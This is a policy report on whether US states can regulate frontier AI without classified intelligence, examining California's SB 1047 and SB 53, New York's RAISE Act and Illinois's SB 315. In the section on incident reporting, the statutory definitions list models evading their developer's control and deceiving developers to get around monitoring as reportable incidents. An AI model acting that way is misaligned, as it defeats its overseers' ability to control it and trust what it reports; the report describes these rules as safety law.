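# State regulators and classified threat information on frontier AI

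## What is classified, who may see it, and what states regulate

Several US states have passed or considered laws on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. These laws usually define such models by the computing power used to train them. Opponents argue that states cannot set sound rules against biological attacks, cyberattacks or foreign espionage because the intelligence on those threats is classified and state officials cannot see it. Defenders reply that states don't need classified information to require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and that the federal government already shares threat information with them.

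The opponents' claim, which this report calls the access argument, depends on what the federal government may classify and whom it allows to see classified information. Presidents have set most of those rules by executive order.

### How classification works

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) is the main text on classification. It sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads, other officials the president designates, and federal officials with a written delegation may initially classify information. People who later quote or summarize the material must carry over its markings. No state official can classify or declassify anything.

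An official may classify information only if it belongs to one of eight listed categories and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The categories include intelligence sources and methods, vulnerabilities of infrastructure, scientific matters relating to national security, and the development of weapons of mass destruction, so each of the three risks in dispute falls under at least one. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, which matters a good deal for biology.

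The government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. If an AI developer tests its own model at its own expense, the results therefore fall outside the classification system, however alarming they are. But they can be classified if the developer does the work as a federal contractor or grantee. A contractor who produces information that seems to require classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Nuclear-weapons information is an exception, since a statute classifies it as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

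Under the 2009 order, a person may read classified information only if they have been found eligible by a federal agency head or someone acting for the agency head, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a need to know the particular information. The finding of eligibility is commonly called a security clearance. A clearance alone gives nobody access to any specific document, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains.

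A state AI regulator would be most likely to fail the need-to-know condition. The order defines need to know as a determination within the executive branch that the recipient requires the information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function." That wording does not require the function to be federal, and the order expressly includes state governments among the entities with which agencies may share classified material. A state official drafting a rule on AI and bioweapons could therefore make a fair case for qualifying, but a federal agency decides, and the order gives the official no right that a court could enforce. An agency head may waive the eligibility requirement in an emergency, to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but writing a regulation seems very unlikely to count as such an emergency.

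### State officials, governors and members of Congress

A state cannot clear its own people, because only a federal agency can find them eligible. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) set up a sponsorship system in which a federal agency recommends a state official for access and determines eligibility. The clearance normally goes no higher than Secret, but the sponsor may go higher case by case if the official has a "demonstrated and foreseeable need" for higher access.

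The Department of Homeland Security's implementing directive, *Classified National Security Information Program* (2012), lists the positions whose holders may be sponsored for a clearance. The department told agencies to keep state clearances to the minimum necessary. At state level, the eligible positions are senior homeland security and emergency management officials, senior law enforcement and public health officials, and other senior staff responsible for advising the governor on homeland security. Police, health officials and first responders who sit on federally sponsored bodies may also qualify, including those at fusion centers, where federal and state officials analyze threat information together.

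State legislators are not on that list. The 2010 order defines state personnel more loosely, including "other elected or appointed officials of a State," and a determined sponsor could presumably use that wording to include a legislator. But being a legislator does not by itself qualify someone for the program. Working on AI rules would not by itself qualify the staff of a state office that regulates AI either, so they would need to qualify through some homeland security role.

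Unlike other state officials, a governor who signs a nondisclosure agreement may receive classified information without a background investigation, provided that the responsible federal official finds no disqualifying conduct. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info* called this provision the closest thing in the 2010 order to a policy innovation. The Department of Homeland Security limited this access to counterterrorism and homeland security missions, and an agency may withhold material that bears on an investigation touching the governor's own office. The governor cannot delegate the access. A governor could therefore, in principle, read a Secret assessment of a biological threat and veto a bill because of it, but be unable to show the assessment to the uncleared legislator who wrote the bill.

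Members of Congress need no clearance to see classified information because, as Daniel Schuman says in the podcast *Can Congress Access Classified Information?*, they are constitutional officers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), every member of the House swears a secrecy oath once per Congress, but the Senate imposes no such oath on its members. Staff generally need both a clearance and a nondisclosure agreement, and a representative may have no more than two cleared people in the office. Committees control much of what other members can see, and a member outside the House intelligence committee may get the full documents, a briefing or nothing.

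Congress and the executive branch disagree about who decides whether a congressional staff member has a "need to know" classified information. Congressional rules leave the decision to the congressional office concerned, while the executive branch holds that it belongs to the agency where the information originated, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* by the government watchdog group POGO. Congress can press its position through budgets and oversight hearings, but a state legislature has no such leverage over a federal agency.

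Access also comes with restrictions on use. Information that a federal agency gives a state remains under federal control, and state disclosure laws do not apply to it. The Federation of American Scientists observed that "information sharing" implies not sharing with anyone who lacks clearance, and called it a mixed blessing that some qualified people may choose to forgo. Legislators and regulators usually have to defend a rule in public, and a cleared official could not cite the classified information that justified it. This supports the access argument, but less than it first seems to, because Congress also legislates mostly in public.

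### Tear lines

Agencies can share some classified reporting more widely by using a tear line, the part of an intelligence report written to be shared at a lower classification or with none. The name comes from the idea of tearing the page at that point and passing on the lower half. The 2009 order sets out the general principle by requiring officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and, whenever practicable, either put the classified portion in a separate addendum or prepare a version for release at the lowest possible level.

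Under the "write-for-release principle" in a Department of Homeland Security directive, agencies sharing a report with states should first try to strip it down to an unclassified version, and consider clearances for state officials if that version is inadequate. The unclassified version usually omits how the government learned something, but may keep the warning itself. A state official who reads only the warning has less to go on in judging how reliable it is. Whether that matters depends on the decision. A health department preparing for an attack next month needs more confidence in the source than a legislature choosing which companies must publish a safety plan.

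### Threat information and capability information

Much of the argument over state AI laws confuses two kinds of information that different people hold. Threat information covers who intends to do harm, by what means, and how able they are. Capability information covers what a given model can do, and comes from testing it.

In biology, for example, threat information might be that a particular extremist group is trying to obtain a pathogen and has recruited a microbiologist. An intelligence or law enforcement agency would normally hold that information. Capability information would include whether a model can talk a person with little training through growing that pathogen, and the model's developer is likely to have it first.

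In cybersecurity, threat information might be that a foreign military unit has chosen American water utilities as targets. Intelligence agencies may know this, and so may security companies that watch the attackers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, federal and foreign approaches to frontier AI by the think tank CSIS, gives a real example of capability information. When the AI company Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release in April 2026, the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems led the White House to briefly consider a government review of the most capable models before release. The ability was discussed publicly, so no one needed a clearance to learn of it.

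Espionage is the hardest of the three to divide into threat information and capability information. The presence of a foreign intelligence service's agent on a developer's staff is among the most closely guarded threat information, and counterintelligence officers typically have it. What the stolen model would do for that service is capability information, which the developer's own tests can show. A rule on espionage also depends on how well the developer protects its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model). This is a third kind of information, and the developer knows it better than anyone.

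Information about AI capabilities starts out mostly with companies and is usually not classified, though a company can keep its test results confidential as trade secrets. A state can pass a law requiring companies to disclose this information, but it cannot require the federal government to disclose what it keeps secret.

The federal government holds some capability information of its own, chiefly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models with their developers' consent. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists its tasks as evaluating the national security risks of AI models, producing guidelines for the security of AI systems, and assessing the threat from American adversaries' use of AI. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 CAISI had agreements with Google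 DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release.

CAISI's own findings are federal information, so officials could classify those that meet the other conditions of the 2009 order. In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The distinction between secret threats and unclassified capabilities is therefore a rule of thumb, and it may become less reliable.

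### The state measures

Four state measures recur in the dispute. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced the lighter SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The three enacted measures mainly require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while those closer to existing industry practice have become law.

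### The access argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Sound rules on frontier AI must be calibrated, meaning that their thresholds and strictness must match the size of the risk.
2. Calibrating them requires threat information.
3. That information is classified.
4. State officials cannot get it.

The conclusion that states cannot set sound rules on frontier AI depends on each premise holding without exception, and each is more plausible in a weaker form. Some rules need careful calibration, but others perhaps need very little. A limit on how much help a model may give with a dangerous pathogen has to be set at some level, whereas a duty to publish one's own safety plan lets the developer choose the limits. (Even then, a legislature must decide which developers the duty covers and which incidents they must report.) Where calibration does matter, information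 about what models can do may provide part of the basis for it. Not all threat information is secret, and some appears in newspapers. The orders give state officials limited access to the secret information, with more for a governor or a homeland security adviser than for a legislator. It is about right to say that state officials seldom get this information and cannot quote it, but an overstatement to say that they cannot get it.

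Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation is strongest for the development of general-purpose models and the extreme risks that come with them. They argue that the federal government already employs scientists and national security specialists and can attract technical talent more easily than a state can. This argument does not depend on secrecy, so it would survive even if the argument from classified information failed. Expertise and access to intelligence are separate problems for a state, which could hire experts and still lack intelligence, or receive intelligence and have nobody able to interpret it.

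The state measures, the three kinds of risk, and the federal government's record of sharing information with states test each premise. The relevant questions in each case are what the state had to decide, what information it needed, who held that information, and whether it was actually secret.

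## California's SB 1047: the argument as it was first made

The access argument was already part of the debate over SB 1047. Two writers who wanted Congress to preempt such bills with federal law made it most explicitly in June 2024, three months before the veto. Whether the argument applies to SB 1047 depends on which decisions the bill would have left to state officials.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or "materially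 enable" what the bill called critical harm, and keep records of the results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would therefore have done nearly all the testing themselves, and their results would mostly have fallen outside the classification system.

### What state officials would have decided

The legislature made one of the main decisions itself when it defined critical harm. The definition covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. Legislators needed neither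 threat information nor capability information to write this definition. A biological attack that kills large numbers of people is a grave harm whoever carries it out, and legislators could not have used intelligence reports to decide whether the cyberattack threshold should be $500 million or $300 million. Such reports might have helped them judge how likely these harms were, and so whether the bill's benefits justified its burdens.

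The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. To apply this exclusion, officials would have had to compare a model's answers with public sources, which takes capability information and a good library. (Nuclear weapons are harder, since it may take classified knowledge to tell whether an answer is right.)

Developers' central duty under the bill was to take reasonable care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they could not release a model that did. Deciding whether a risk is unreasonable requires some estimate of its size. The risk that a model will enable a biological attack depends on how much help it gives and how many people want to carry one out, so a full estimate would use both capability and threat information. But the state would rarely have needed a full estimate, because a court judging a developer's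 care would have looked at the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risk. All of this is information about companies, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted protocols and audit reports. The list of factors was not exhaustive, so a court could also have heard evidence about threats, but it could hardly have found a developer careless for ignoring intelligence that nobody had shown it.

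Threat information mattered more to the duty to protect models from theft, and here the access argument has some force against SB 1047. The bill would have required protections "appropriate in light of the risks," including the risk from advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced attackers who try to stay inside an organization's systems for a long time. How much protection is appropriate depends partly on which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal models and how good they are at it, and some of that is secret. The developer would have made the judgment first, and an attorney general who later challenged it might well have lacked the best evidence.

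From 2026, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations and guidance that California's Government Operations Agency drafted under the bill. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, late amendments replaced a broader Frontier Model Division with this board. One seat was for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one for an expert in critical infrastructure cybersecurity, and one for an expert in AI safety. The bill didn't require members to hold security clearances or give them a channel to federal intelligence. A former weapons official could have brought experience and judgment to the board. But even if that member still held a clearance, a federal agency would have had to agree that the board's work created a need to know before sharing classified information.

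To approve guidance on preventing critical harm, the board would mostly have needed capability information and some knowledge of which safeguards work. Threat information could have helped it decide whether, for example, developers should put more effort into reducing biological risks than cyber risks, but a board could write sensible guidance on both without ranking them.

The bill provided for calibration most explicitly by requiring later revision of its thresholds. By January 2027, and every year after, the Government Operations Agency was to reset the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law, while the $100 million cost floor stayed in the statute. The agency had to consider how much computing power had gone into models "identified as being reasonably likely" to cause or enable critical harm, the thresholds that federal law and guidance used for similar purposes,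 and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. Information about the models' likely harms would have come mainly from developers' capability tests. Federal thresholds are usually public. A federal agency that knew something alarming could have advised California to lower the threshold without explaining why, although nothing obliged it to give such advice. If the state agency missed its deadline, the original threshold would have remained.

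The attorney general would have enforced the law through civil suits. A first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Brookings reports that Anthropic requested this restriction, and says it prevented the attorney general from suing at all until critical harm was imminent or had happened. However, the bill's final text attaches the condition to the penalties and lists court injunctions separately, so the attorney general may still have been able to sue for an injunction earlier.

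A suit over an imminent risk could have depended on threat information. If federal agents knew that an extremist group was using a particular model to plan an attack, the attorney general might have had good grounds to sue the developer but no way of learning about them. The developer's own actions could also have made a risk imminent, for example if a company was about to release a model that had failed the company's safety tests. Capability information would then have been enough. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents, including the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours. Those reports would have given the state timely information without a request to a federal agency.

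After an attack, the attorney general would have needed evidence that the model had contributed to it. Federal investigators might have held that evidence, and some of it might have been classified. The bill partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions, and the resulting harms, traceable to it. Its requirements would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with the federal government, which would have kept the state out of some classified work.

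### Classified intelligence and the cost to industry

*Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein 2024) discusses an earlier version of the bill. That version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models could not cause the listed harms, and it would have created the Frontier Model Division. Dean Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and Alan Rozenshtein was a law professor who had worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division.

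They raised classified information as a matter of institutional capacity. They first asked whether California, with a $60 billion budget deficit and state pay scales, could recruit the staff to oversee such complex technology. They then asked how state legislators "lacking access to classified intelligence" could weigh safety regulation against "the hobbling of a geopolitically crucial industry." They made the point only in this rhetorical question, and gave no example of the intelligence they meant or of a provision it would have changed.

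Ball and Rozenshtein were concerned about what the country would lose if a rule slowed American developers, which is a different argument from the claim that states cannot calibrate rules without threat information. To weigh that loss, a legislator would want to know how close Chinese developers are to American ones, what a foreign military could do with a lead in AI, and how much American defense and intelligence agencies depend on commercial models. An expert on bioterrorism might know none of this. Intelligence agencies hold some of this information, but anyone can compare the models that companies release, and researchers publish a good deal about the competition.

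The concern about industry also applies to more laws than the concern about regulators' ignorance of threats, which is a weak objection to a duty to publish a safety plan. Any rule that burdens developers could affect competition with other countries, and the objection becomes more serious as the burden grows. It was therefore stronger against SB 1047, which prohibited the release of some models and threatened penalties in the tens of millions of dollars, than against the later SB 53.

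Secret information could, however, support stricter rules as well as looser ones. If American models were further ahead than the public knew, slowing their developers a little might do less damage than Ball and Rozenshtein feared, and the models would be more tempting to steal. A legislature without this information may regulate too much or too little. This is a reason to leave the decision to someone better informed, but only if they intend to make it. Ball and Rozenshtein suggested that Congress's failure to regulate might be a deliberate choice, citing a Senate roadmap that favored research spending and the enforcement of existing laws. They did not claim that Congress based that choice on classified information.

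Ball and Rozenshtein's most fundamental concern was that Californians might accept a different balance of risk and benefit from other Americans, and that California, as home to most of the leading AI companies, could impose its preference on everybody. Classified intelligence was not central to their case. Security clearances for every legislator would not solve that problem or prevent the patchwork of state rules to which they also objected. They proposed, among other things, reserving technical standards for federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). They chose NIST for its technical expertise and did not mention access to classified information.

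### Immature science and published evidence

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected on different grounds in an August 7, 2024 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy" and wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were significantly underdeveloped. Developers could not yet confirm with confidence that a model could cause critical harm, she argued, because no standardized test existed. She also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, and thought the bill neglected demonstrable problems such as discrimination and misinformation.

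Lofgren did not mention classified information, and her objection applies to federal regulators as much as to states. A federal agency enforcing the same duty would have lacked the same tests, because nobody had invented them, and access to intelligence would not have changed that. Her letter is also hard to reconcile with the access argument. She thought the evidence for catastrophic risk was mostly missing, while the access argument depends on there being important evidence that states cannot see. Both could be true if classified research contained evidence that published research lacked, but she did not suggest this.

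Wiener's August 11 reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), drew on published evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly identified help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models, and NIST had listed it as an area of concern. Bloomberg had reported that national security experts had found that advanced models were approaching a dangerous level of ability in building biological weapons. Wiener quoted an expert who had tested one of the models intensively and found that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year.

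Almost all of this is capability information, and it reached a state senator through company documents, a federal publication and the press. It is too weak to calibrate a detailed rule. An expert's remark to a journalist is not a measure of how much a model raises the odds of a successful attack, and companies had described only a potential threat, not a measured one. But Wiener was defending a duty to test models for dangerous abilities and to take reasonable steps if the tests found any. For that, he needed only enough evidence to make testing worthwhile, and the published record seems to meet that standard.

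In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi made a similar point for Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He argued that uncertainty about what models could do was a reason to require testing. He added that leading developers had already promised the White House to do such testing, so they could hardly call it impossible. This answers part of Lofgren's objection. A company can run the tests it has, but without an agreed standard, a court would still have trouble deciding whether those tests were good enough.

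### Borrowing federal standards

Wiener addressed the lack of settled standards by referring to federal ones. When he announced the bill in February 2024, his office said the bill would carry forward the work of a new federal consortium on AI measurement and help write the consortium's best practices into state law. The final text required developers to "consider" applicable guidance from the AI Safety Institute and NIST, along with industry best practices. It set a stricter duty for state officials, whose auditing rules and guidance on preventing critical harm had to be at least consistent with guidance from the two federal bodies.

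A state law that refers to federal guidance can partly substitute for access to classified information. Federal scientists can consult intelligence agencies, decide what precautions a danger requires, and publish the precautions without the intelligence behind them. A state that adopts the guidance then benefits from information that its officials never see. This resembles a tear line, except that federal officials pass on a recommended practice instead of a warning. If the federal guidance changes because of a new threat, the state's requirements can change too, without another vote in the legislature.

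The method works only if the federal guidance exists, and in August 2024 the two sides disagreed about whether it did. Lofgren wrote that the bill required firms to follow guidance that did not yet exist. Other House Democrats made a similar claim, and Gandhi replied that the bill imposed no such requirement and that NIST had released its guidance in July. The final text supports him on the first point, since a developer who considered the guidance and had good reason to depart from it would have complied. Wiener was more careful on the second point, acknowledging that NIST had issued only a draft but arguing that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never legislating.

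A state that borrows standards also depends on federal officials to keep them up to date, and those officials may weaken the guidance or stop issuing it. The state cannot tell whether a recommendation reflects classified findings, ordinary engineering judgment or political pressure. General guidance for developers is also of little use to an attorney general who needs to know whether a particular attack is about to happen. But for setting minimum practices, borrowed standards give a state much of what access to classified findings would.

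### The congressional delegation

On August 15, Lofgren and seven other Democratic House members from California wrote to Newsom to oppose the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes passages from the letter. In these, the members repeated that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were in their infancy. They said the bill focused on extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks, and they predicted "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit." They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users did with open-source models. None of the quoted passages refers to classified information.

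Two of the signers, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), expanded on their reasons four days later in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly. They wrote that the country should deal with the risk of AI-assisted weapons through federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them. They doubted that California could stop people from getting dangerous open-source models, since a developer in another state could release them on the internet. They also argued that states should sometimes defer to Congress when the federal interest is substantial, and that only the federal government could negotiate international rules. These arguments are about jurisdiction and do not depend on any information being classified.

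Lofgren and Eshoo did claim expertise and experience. They cited fifteen Science Committee hearings since 2019 in which AI risks had been a major focus, a committee staff that included scientists and engineers, and regular contact with experts at the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and elsewhere. They did not suggest that they had seen intelligence that California's legislators had not. As members of Congress they did not need clearances, so they were better placed than most critics to say that secret information counted against the bill. That they did not say so is only weak evidence that no such information existed, because they may never have asked for it and could not have quoted it if they had seen it.

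They also addressed the question that Ball and Rozenshtein had said state legislators could not answer. They wrote that all the evidence suggested the United States was ahead of China in AI, and that the country had to take great care not to lose its lead by damaging innovation. They gave no source for the first claim, but whatever they had read, the conclusion itself was not secret, because they stated it in a public letter to a state official.

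### OpenAI's letter and the former defense officials

OpenAI (2024) joined the opposition on August 21 with a letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. One heading read "National security matters should be regulated at the federal level." Kwon wrote that the federal government was best placed to manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because its agencies had in-depth policy and technical expertise. He named NIST, the AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council and the defense and intelligence agencies, among others. He argued that states competing with these agencies for scarce talent would dilute the available expertise and make policy less effective.

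Kwon's argument was about people and resources. He did not mention classification or say that California lacked information, although a reader could take the intelligence agencies on the list as an allusion to secrets. A state can obtain people and resources if it pays enough, but federal agencies would probably lose some as a result. SB 1047 would have reduced that loss by leaving the testing to developers and the yearly checks to private auditors. The state would still have needed people who could write the auditing rules and understand the reports.

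Wiener responded that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. This was a fair description of OpenAI's letter, which was mostly about which government should regulate. His office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) also cited endorsements from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed the Department of Defense's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense.

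These endorsements came from two people with long experience of defense policy, which counts against the idea that anyone with inside knowledge of national security would see that the bill was unsound. They may have drawn on classified work, but they could not have told Wiener what they had learned from it, and he could not have checked whether it was relevant or up to date. California gained their judgment but no access to intelligence. Rozenshtein, who also had a background in national security, reached the opposite conclusion. A legislature that relies on former officials must therefore decide which of them to believe without being able to examine what they know.

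### Newsom's veto

The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to the Office of Senator Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Business groups urged Newsom to reject it. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from two technology trade associations, warned that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security" and harm innovation and the state's economy. The national security warning is close to Ball and Rozenshtein's concern about a geopolitically important industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts.

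In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He thought that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." Newsom was asking for better calibration, which is the first premise of the access argument, but the information he found missing was about capabilities.

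He also rejected the conclusion that opponents draw from the access argument, replying "I disagree" to those who said California had no role in regulating the technology's potential national security implications. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, as long as it rested on evidence and science. As an example of the right kind of work, he cited the AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks. The institute was among the bodies whose guidance SB 1047 told developers to consider. He also cited his own agencies' analyses of how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure, which show that the state was already assessing some threats itself.

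Newsom did not mention classified information in his veto message. As governor, he might have seen intelligence that influenced him and been unable to say so. But Wiener could examine and answer every reason he gave. When Lofgren welcomed the veto, she too called for a framework based on empirical data and for federal action.

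## California, New York and Illinois: laws built on disclosure and incident reports

After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to work out how the state should regulate frontier AI. The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

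The legislature credited the group with "sound principles" and made the case for disclosure in the act's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. Developers study the effects of their own technology, and legislators reasoned that people would trust AI more if they could see what the companies learn. They also expected openness to make companies more accountable and help competition, and incident reports to let officials follow what models do after release. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but legislators found that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. On this view, the information that matters is inside companies, and nothing in the findings suggests that the state also needed intelligence reports.

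An amendment that became law in March 2026 finalized New York's RAISE Act. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the act and California's SB 53 require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois's SB 315 repeats much of California's wording, so most of what follows about SB 53 applies to all three laws.

### The argument from disclosure

A state that wants to limit the danger from frontier models can set the limits itself, but then it has to know how large the danger is. It can instead require each developer to set its own limits, publish them, keep to them and report serious failures. The developer then uses its own test results to decide how strict the limits should be. State officials only need to find out whether the company published a plan, followed it, told the truth about it and reported incidents on time. These are facts about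 the company, and few are likely to be classified.

One weakness of the argument is that developers usually lack threat information too. A company may therefore set its thresholds too high or too low, and a disclosure law does not correct the mistake. However, a federal agency that knows of a threat can warn the company directly. If the company then makes a material change to its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, except for anything it must withhold to protect national security. Intelligence could therefore influence a safety plan that a state enforces without any state official having seen the intelligence.

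### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers," which, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks from models it uses internally. The law doesn't prescribe what the framework must say about any of these subjects, but the developer must follow the framework it publishes.

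When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Separately, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could be valuable because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. However, the duty applies only to assessments the company has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an Institute for Law & AI article, that such a duty gives companies a reason to make fewer or less rigorous assessments unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them.

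"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

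The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. The term covers

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

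Only deception is reportable before anyone has suffered harm.

The laws differ more in their administration, as the table shows.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred |
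| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) describes the difference as a marked departure. But a company could perhaps delay a New York report by being slow to make the "determination" that starts the reporting period. Illinois's wording leaves less room for this, because the period starts when the company has the facts. In all three states, a warning about imminent danger goes to the appropriate authority for the incident, such as the police, which may not be the office that handles ordinary reports.

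The whistleblower rules give officials a second source of information inside a company. California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. They don't have to wait for a reportable incident. Illinois's protections are much the same. New York requires developers to register instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

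*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies the yearly audit as the main way Illinois goes beyond the other two states. An independent auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with its disclosure duties and its own framework. The auditor may see unredacted material, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on company premises and can restrict note-taking.

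In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Illinois's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later violation. For a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Under SB 1047, penalties could have reached tens of millions of dollars.

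### Secret material under the three laws

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States," or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. Illinois has the same rule. The developer decides what to redact, and neither law requires it to consult a federal agency or send state officials the unredacted version.

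Disclosure laws work less well when a developer's own framework depends on secrets. Suppose a federal agency tells a developer in confidence that a certain kind of laboratory advice is more dangerous than it looks, and the developer adds a threshold to its framework in response. If the developer redacted the threshold, state officials would know that it existed but not what it was. They could not check whether the company was keeping to it unless the attorney general obtained the full text, presumably through a lawsuit. A classified threshold would be even harder to check, because officials would also need federal permission to read it.

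SB 53 avoids some of these conflicts because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity and the act makes the same exception for federal contracts as SB 1047 did.

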